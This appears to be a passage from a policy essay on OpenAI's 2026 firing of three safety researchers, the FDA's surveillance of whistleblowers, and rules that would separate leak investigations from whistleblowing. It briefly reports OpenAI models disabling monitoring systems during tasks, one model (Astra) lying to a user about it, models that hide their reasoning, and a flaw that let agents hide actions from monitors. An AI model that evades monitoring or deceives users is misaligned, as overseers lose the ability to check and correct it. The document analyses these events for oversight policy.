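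The researchers have been less certain about OpenAI's motive. Korbak wrote on 8 October that he believed the company had fired him because he had spent months warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni first said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. After the Journal's article appeared, he wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Such a mistake would not be retaliation, but it could frighten colleagues nearly as much, because being right about a danger would not protect them from being fired by mistake.

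Their worry about monitoring was reasonable, whatever led to the dismissals. The Hans India also reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases of its models disabling monitoring systems during tasks. In one, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has said from the start that the three mishandled sensitive information. When the Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, people familiar with the matter said the company had told employees that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* (2026). OpenAI did not identify the information or the organisation.

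The company replied to the researchers' letter on 9 October with a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. It said the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It also said it forgave good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later told the Journal that using Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

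OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source. In a statement on 9 October, the company praised their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" and agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models needs an industry-wide commitment. Two days earlier, a research leader had told staff that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI was not trying to silence them, because a company can agree with a recommendation in public and still want to get rid of the employee who keeps pressing it.

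Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI gave for the firings were "probably pretextual", meaning that they hid the real one. He considers them weak and notes that they differed for each person, although OpenAI fired all three at the same time. The timing proves little, since a company dismissing three colleagues would probably not want the first to warn the others. An investigation of three people's records could also find three separate breaches. It is more troubling that OpenAI says it found something worse than the researchers have admitted, but has given them and the public no way to check. Employers often keep such details private, however, partly because they may have to defend the decision in court.

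All three had been outspoken about safety, which looks suspicious, but an honest inquiry might also have questioned mostly safety researchers because the leak concerned a subject they work on. Suppose the security team interviewed 20 people and dismissed three without regard to their views. The chance that all three had criticised the company's safety decisions would be about 11% if 10 of the 20 had done so, and about 49% if 16 had. Without naming anyone, OpenAI could publish how many people it interviewed and how many of them worked on safety.

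### No published account mentions a language model

No published report says OpenAI used a language model in this inquiry. The Journal's reconstruction, the most detailed account available, describes interviews, phones and Signal chats. OpenAI's public statements do not mention an AI tool either.

The leak-finding version of ChatGPT that The Information described in February would have suited this inquiry, which began with a published article. A search of Slack for discussions of models that hide their reasoning would probably have found Balesni's link to Greenblatt's proposal, and a search for Greenblatt's name would have found Korbak's messages to him. However, a manager could have told the security team the same things from memory, because Balesni had posted the link in front of two dozen people and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. The choice of suspects therefore doesn't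 show how the investigators found them.

The case shows that a leak inquiry at a frontier developer can end in the dismissal of people who had objected to what leaked, even if the company doesn't publicly accuse them of leaking it. The investigation also extended to the researchers' personal phones, and an employee may be fired solely for refusing to unlock hers.

But nobody can tell from this case whether AI made the three easier to identify, because they had raised their concerns openly. A better test would be a company identifying an anonymous whistleblower through an AI search that its staff could not have done by hand, but no such case is public.

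The effect on other employees is uncertain too. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and the people who contact a fired colleague are probably those most upset by the firing. Still, employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm his account under their own names.

### The House Democrats' letter

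Representative Greg Casar said after the first reports that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

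The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and said OpenAI had fired them for sharing information with an outside safety group. The researchers say they gave outsiders nothing confidential and had permission for their contacts. If so, their whistleblowing consisted mainly of warnings inside the company, including Balesni's to a board member. If they mishandled secrets, as OpenAI says, whether they were also blowing the whistle depends on what the secrets were and who received them.

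OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by the start of December, though it may have replied privately. It answered an earlier letter from Rep. Greg Casar, about the Hugging Face attack, on 31 August. Casar called that response insufficient because it left out the logs he had asked for (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

OpenAI was free to ignore such letters, but that may soon change. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A committee could then subpoena OpenAI's investigation file, which would probably show how the company chose its suspects and whether it used a language model to do so.

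The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers object that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised.

### Aschenbrenner and the January 2026 dismissal

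OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Zvi's summary of his account, the company had already admonished him for sharing his security memo with the board, and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. He says the brainstorming document it cited as the leak contained nothing secret, and that sharing such documents with outside researchers was normal at OpenAI.

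He had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign after it briefly removed Altman in November 2023. If OpenAI wanted a reason to dismiss him, its motive could have been his security warnings, his stance on the board or both. OpenAI had not responded to his account when Zvi wrote about it more than a week later. In July 2024, the company told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

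Aschenbrenner and Balesni each sent a document about AI to an outside researcher, and each says he first took out the sensitive parts. Safety researchers often need comments from people at other organisations, so many of them will have sent such documents. A company that wants to dismiss one of them can probably find a line in them that someone could call confidential. Searching old documents with a language model would make that quicker, but Aschenbrenner's case suggests that a determined employer doesn't need one.

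Other employees have since made similar complaints about OpenAI's security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. These complaints make Aschenbrenner's warning look more reasonable, but they don't show why OpenAI fired him.

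The disputed dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, which OpenAI said was for discrimination, is less relevant because no leak investigation has been reported and Beiermeister had objected to an adult-content feature that OpenAI had announced, not to a hidden danger.

Critics of OpenAI see a pattern in these dismissals, and Wang has said that she and her colleagues were not the first employees it pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". But a large company will dismiss some critics for ordinary reasons. If OpenAI had 3,000 staff, dismissed 2% of them a year, and one in ten had criticised its safety decisions in writing, it would dismiss about six critics a year even if it paid no attention to their views. Five contested dismissals between April 2024 and October 2026 are not enough to show that it dismisses critics more often than other staff. A comparison of the two rates would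 be much better evidence, but OpenAI has not published one.

### The FDA's monitoring of its own scientists

More is known about the FDA case because official investigators obtained the agency's records. A group of scientists in the FDA's medical device centre believed the agency was approving unsafe devices. According to *Statement of Senator Charles E. Grassley* (Grassley, 2014), they took their concerns to the incoming president's transition team, to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives whistleblowers' reports. National newspapers covered their complaints in January 2009. In March 2010 The New York Times reported allegations that the agency had ignored radiation warnings about some devices.

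Device makers have to give the FDA confidential information to get their products approved, and an official who discloses it may be committing a crime. Managers suspected that the scientists had released information from a GE Healthcare application, according to Citeline's *CDRH Employee Surveillance Went Too Far, OIG, Lawmakers Say*. In April 2010 the FDA started monitoring the scientists. A contractor installed Spector 360 on their computers, a program that took screenshots in quick succession.

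The FDA was looking for leaked trade secrets, but its software recorded whatever appeared on the scientists' screens. AP's *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014) reports that it picked up their emails to members of Congress, which federal law protects. The House Oversight Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014) found that it also captured messages to journalists and to the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

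Lower-level officials also extended the monitoring from one suspected whistleblower to a group of five without proper authorisation, according to *Lawmakers' report*, a 2014 news article on the committee's findings. The FDA had no clear policy on how long the monitoring could last, and no one told the contractors whether the law limited what they could collect. So the search could widen without any manager deciding that the FDA should read its scientists' letters to Congress.

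The official investigators disagreed about how serious this was. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, thought the agency had reasonable concerns about leaks and noted that a logon notice had told staff about monitoring. But its *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) faulted the device centre for not fully assessing beforehand, with timely legal advice, whether the monitoring respected whistleblower protections and the limits on government searches.

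Staff working for two Republicans, Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Chuck Grassley, went further and concluded that the FDA had broken the law insofar as it captured messages to Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, according to BioCentury's *Congressional report*. House Democrats defended the monitoring at a hearing and cited the inspector general's findings. Politics may have influenced how harshly each side judged the agency, but the two reports agree that the main failure was starting the monitoring before the FDA had worked out what it was allowed to read.

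A frontier developer could make the same mistake with a language model. The FDA's software collected everything from a few people, and somebody had to go through the screenshots. A language model could search every employee's messages and show investigators only those that matched a leaked document. That would expose fewer private messages to human readers, but it would bring thousands of people who were never suspects into the search. The matches would include a lawful report that quoted the leaked document.

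The FDA also differs from an AI company in important ways. The scientists were government employees, so they were protected by constitutional limits on government searches, which generally don't apply to private employers. They had also already complained to Congress, so the FDA did not need software to learn that they were critics. The monitoring could, however, reveal whom they were still talking to and what they were saying.

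The FDA notified staff at log-on that it might monitor them, but the notice did not limit what managers could do with a message to Congress once they had it. The FDA issued an interim policy on monitoring in September 2013, more than three years after the screenshots began.

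## Rules that could separate theft from whistleblowing

A developer that wanted to catch thieves without exposing employees who report dangers would have to decide in advance what it may read, which the FDA failed to do, and give someone the power to check that it keeps to those limits. No frontier developer appears to have published such rules for searching its staff's records. The closest working precedent is guidance that the US government wrote for its own agencies while the FDA case was still in the news.

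### The guidance to US agencies

The Office of Special Counsel, to which the FDA's scientists had complained, issued the guidance in June 2012. RAPS's *Agency Takes Aim at FDA in Whistleblowing Guidance* observed that the guidance's language largely fitted the FDA's situation. Two White House budget officials, VanRoekel and Bershteyn (2012), wrote a cover note, *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies*, urging agencies to make sure their monitoring did not discourage staff from reporting wrongdoing through the proper channels.

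Carolyn Lerner, then the Special Counsel, did not ask agencies to stop monitoring, and accepted that it serves legitimate purposes. She warned them against three uses of it:

- deliberately targeting an employee's report to her office or to an inspector general, or a draft of one;
- monitoring the employee's communications with those offices because she had made a report;
- targeting her emails or files simply because she had made a protected disclosure.

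Lerner wrote that any of these could lead to a finding that the agency had retaliated. An employee could therefore have a claim over the search itself, even if nobody dismissed or demoted her. California's SB 53 bans retaliation but does not specify whether a search can count.

The 2012 guidance depends heavily on the word "deliberate". A language model searching everyone's files for a leaked document might find a draft complaint that quotes it, even though nobody had targeted the complaint's author. The guidance also covered only reports to the Special Counsel and inspectors general.

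The Office of Special Counsel updated this memorandum and another on non-disclosure agreements in 2018, according to its *OSC Issues Guidance to Agencies on Implementing New Whistleblower Protections* (2018). In *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns*, POGO interpreted the new guidance as covering insider threat programmes as well. POGO had a particular interest in the subject because it is the watchdog group whose correspondence the FDA's software had captured. The 2018 version still appears in the Office of Special Counsel's *Policies*, but there seem to be no public figures on whether agencies changed their searches because of it.

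The guidance does not bind private companies, but a developer could copy Lerner's three warnings into its own rules with almost no loss of security, because none of them prevents a search for stolen files. The developer would need further rules to deal with lawful reports that a search turns up by accident.

### Searching only for defined harms

A developer could list the harms that justify a search, such as moving model weights, source code or training data out of the company, and forbid searches for anything else. The list would matter most after a newspaper published a story. In the earlier example, the newspaper reported that a model had hidden its reasoning and that managers had cut its testing. A rival couldn't use either fact to build a model, so a strict list would not have allowed the search that produced 12 suspects. The company could still interview people, but it would lose its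 fastest way of tracing embarrassing leaks, including some that do real commercial harm, such as a leaked launch date.

A vague list would not separate theft from whistleblowing, because "unauthorised disclosure of confidential information" describes both selling the weights and warning a reporter about the tests. Even a precise list would not keep safety staff out of every investigation. The Information's article about Astra concerned a model's design, which any developer would want on its list, so OpenAI could have searched for the source under this rule and might still have questioned the same three researchers.

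Limiting searches to the movement of data would also miss some spies. For example, Abdulrahman Alfozan's alleged questions about officials meeting Saudi ministers did not involve moving any file out of the company. If the list included covert recording, OpenAI could have searched for such questions only after staff had found the device.

### Leaving out messages to regulators, lawyers, hotlines and evaluators

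The simplest way to protect these messages is to filter them by address. Before the model reads anything, software removes every message to or from an agreed list of regulators, legislators, lawyers, hotline staff and evaluators. The software should not record how many messages it removes for each employee, because those counts would show the security team who had been in contact with people on the list.

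A thief might use a listed address to smuggle out files. The company could prevent most of this by limiting how much data employees can send there. A limit of 25 megabytes a day would allow 25 one-megabyte reports, but sending a terabyte of weights would take about 110 years. A one-page description of a training method would still fit within the limit, although the thief would need an accomplice at a listed address to receive it.

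The company might be tempted to take some regulators off the list. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SB 53 protects safety staff who take certain warnings to the same attorney general. An employee who writes to that office may now be helping OpenAI's opponent in court, so the company's lawyers would have a reason to want to know who she is. OpenAI has not published such a list, and the lawsuit would make it harder for the company to agree to one.

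However, most of a whistleblower's trail, such as her drafts and questions to colleagues, has no address that identifies it as whistleblowing. A language model could try to recognise this material from its content. If staff wrote 300 drafts and questions a year in connection with lawful reports, and the model recognised 90% of them, the security team could still find the other 30. To hide the 270, the model would have to label them, and a stored list of the labels would be the best register of whistleblowers in the company. If the software deleted each label immediately, nobody could later check how often the model was wrong.

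### Approval from outside security and management

A developer could require its security team to get approval before searching a named person's records. The approver would be someone outside both the team and management, such as a retired judge or a specialist appointed by the board. The team would state the suspected harm, the evidence, the records wanted and the dates. The main drawback is delay. Linwei Ding booked a one-way flight within a week of Google questioning him, so the approver would have to answer within hours. In an emergency, the team could search first and request approval the next day.

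A leak search starts without a name, so an investigator could easily get around the rule. She could ask for everyone who opened the results file and get 12 names without needing permission. The rule should therefore apply before the tool reveals any names. The tool could first show only that 12 people match, and the approver could then decide whether the harm justifies identifying them. If there is a 60% chance that the source is among the matches, and the approver wants each person named to have at least a 20% chance of being the source, the approver would refuse any list longer than three.

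The approver could also receive reports from the hotline. She would then notice if the security team asked to search someone who had reported a danger the week before, and could examine the team's reasons more closely. But refusing a request could expose the employee. If 5% of requests concern someone who has made a lawful report, and the approver refuses all of these and 10% of the rest, a refusal raises the chance that the person is a whistleblower from 5% to about 34%. She could make refusals less revealing by refusing more of the ordinary requests, which would weaken security somewhat, or by approving narrow searches that leave out anything connected with the report.

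The approver may also grant requests without scrutinizing them. The company pays her, she hears only from the security team, and she will take the blame if she refuses a request and the suspect turns out to be a spy. Publishing how many requests she receives and refuses each year would help outsiders notice if she approved everything.

### A log of queries that outsiders can read

A developer could log every instruction investigators give the model, along with the date, the investigator's name and the results. A board committee or outside auditor could then check whether anyone had asked the model to find employees who had both opened a file and criticised a launch.

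Storing the query log would cost almost nothing. If the security team ran 1,000 queries a year and an auditor spent two minutes on each, reading the whole log would take about 33 hours. Reading a random tenth of it would save only about 30 hours a year, and the auditor would have a 41% chance of seeing any of five improper queries.

The log of investigators' queries would reveal whom the company had suspected of what. It would be useful to a spy, and innocent suspects would not want colleagues to see it, so auditors could read it on company premises without taking copies. The log would also have to be complete, but an investigator could avoid it by running a query through another tool or by asking a manager which employees had been complaining about the tests.

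Outsiders can find gaps that a developer has missed in its own systems. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this. A log of the security team's own searches could also have gaps, and the team would have more reason to leave them unfixed.

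### Notice to staff, and a bar on identifying anonymous reporters

Written notice would tell staff which records the company searches, which harms it is looking for, who approves the searches, and which reporting routes it does not monitor. Because thieves would read the notice too, a company can publish these categories without the details that would help someone evade monitoring. For example, it might disclose that it limits outgoing data but not what size triggers an alert.

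A useful log-on notice, unlike the FDA's, would also limit what managers may do with the monitoring results. The company would need to treat a breach of those limits as seriously as a leak.

SB 53 requires developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel but does not forbid them from trying to identify its users. A company could ban this itself. To be effective, the ban would have to cover indirect methods, such as comparing a report's style with staff messages, checking who opened the hotline's page that day, and asking which employees knew about the problem. The ban would do little harm to security, because the channel carries reports to the company's own people. Dealing with someone who made false accusations through the channel would be harder, but the company could still use the channel to ask for evidence without learning a name.

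The ban is hard to keep while investigating the report. If five people knew that a team had skipped a test, an investigator who asks about the test will soon be talking to all five, and may recognise the reporter without trying. She could make this less likely by reviewing all the team's testing that quarter, but that would take longer, and the team might still guess who the reporter was.

### Evaluators as an alternative to leaking

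Employees would have less need to go to journalists if someone outside the company could already see the evidence. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving METR "employee-like access" so that outsiders could understand its systems nearly as well as it does. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see.

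OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The table compares Anthropic's arrangements with OpenAI's summer pilot and with the four-month project that OpenAI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, agreed on in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Two, whom OpenAI accompanied on site | Six |
| Contact with staff | Staff should share information, with listed exceptions | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and others once Apollo has told OpenAI |
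| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect |

The rules on contact matter most to a worried employee. If she approaches Apollo without being on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Approaching Apollo would identify her to OpenAI without the company having to search for her. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to remain unnoticed.

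Under the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which gives the company some reason not to refuse without good cause. But OpenAI learns from the request that somebody has talked, and the details may show who. Zvi also pointed out that none of OpenAI's four November assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, so an employee's report of a skipped test might fall outside every evaluator's remit.

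The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Developers could suspect anyone who asked for an interview of whistleblowing, so the interviews would also need to hide who had asked. METR could do this by interviewing randomly chosen staff as well. If it interviewed 40 people a month, 35 chosen at random and five at their own request, anyone seen going in would have only a one in eight chance of having asked.

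Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would not harm staff, but an observer in the room would end private interviews. The fear has some basis. METR's *Updates* disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

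Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic's agreement partly does this. Under it, staff should share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category, so the company has to decide in advance what is secret and employees don't have to guess. A full set of rules would also name the approved messaging apps, say whether messages may disappear, and explain what happens after an honest mistake. Such rules might have prevented the dispute over Korbak's use of Signal, whoever was right.

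### The four cases under these rules

The rules would not protect an engineer who sells model weights. Any list of defined harms would include moving weights, the transfer would exceed any sensible size limit, and the buyer is not a regulator. The approver could allow a search of the engineer's records within minutes.

An employee who gave a reporter a launch date would probably escape a model search, because the date isn't on the list. So would a colleague who also told the reporter that the safety team couldn't finish its tests by then. The company would have to put up with the minor leak to avoid exposing the colleague who gave the warning, but it could still discipline either of them if it found out some other way.

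These rules would most help a researcher who tells a regulator about a skipped test. The software would remove her emails to the regulator, she would have copied too few pages to set off an alert, and if an inquiry began, the security team could not search for its source. Her manager might still guess, especially if she had objected to skipping the test. The rules would not help her then, and she would have to rely on the legal protections described earlier.

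Whether the researcher can discuss a risky design with an evaluator depends on the company. At Anthropic she could generally talk to METR about the risk and the test results, but not about model architectures (the models' internal designs). At OpenAI, unless she was on the approved list, an evaluator such as Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing anything of substance with her. If the danger lies in the architecture itself, she can't explain it to either company's evaluators without coming into conflict with the rules on secrets.

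### A sincere warning that contains a trade secret

An employee might believe that her company's new architecture is dangerous because it lets a model do most of its reasoning where nobody can read it. No law forbids that, and a rival would pay a great deal for the design. Her disclosure could do the same damage as a thief's, so a search for stolen designs should flag it, even though she may be right about the danger.

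Researchers can't always remove confidential information from what they disclose. Mikita Balesni says he took the confidential parts out of his proposal before sending it to Ryan Greenblatt. He could do so because he was recommending what companies in general should avoid. A researcher who wants to say that her own company has already built the kind of model he recommended avoiding can't leave that out, and it may be the fact the company is trying to hide. One of Reuters' sources said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

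Whom she tells matters a great deal. A federal official or California's attorney general could receive the details in confidence, and the rule on excluded addresses would keep the security team away from her message. But the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies to suspected violations of law, and there is none here. A journalist would probably publish the secret, and the company would then be entitled to search for her even under a strict list of harms. An evaluator could keep the secret confidential, but Anthropic excludes architectures because it thinks they have a high risk of leaking.

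There may be an exception. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that staff can share architecture with METR after internal approval if the stakes justify it. If the managers who chose the design give that approval, an employee who objects to the design would be asking them for permission to criticise their decision. It would be better for the outsider who approves searches to decide, with advice from someone technical who had not worked on the model.

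Even a well-meaning company would probably let evaluators see its designs too rarely. If a design is worth $500 million and there is a 1% chance that an evaluator would leak it, sharing it costs the company $5 million on average. If the warning were correct, most of the benefit would go to the public, so the company has the same reason to hold back as the employee in the decision model. A regulator could require developers to show architectures to a few evaluators who agree not to work for a rival for some time afterwards. The company could then no longer refuse, but the 1% risk of a leak would remain.
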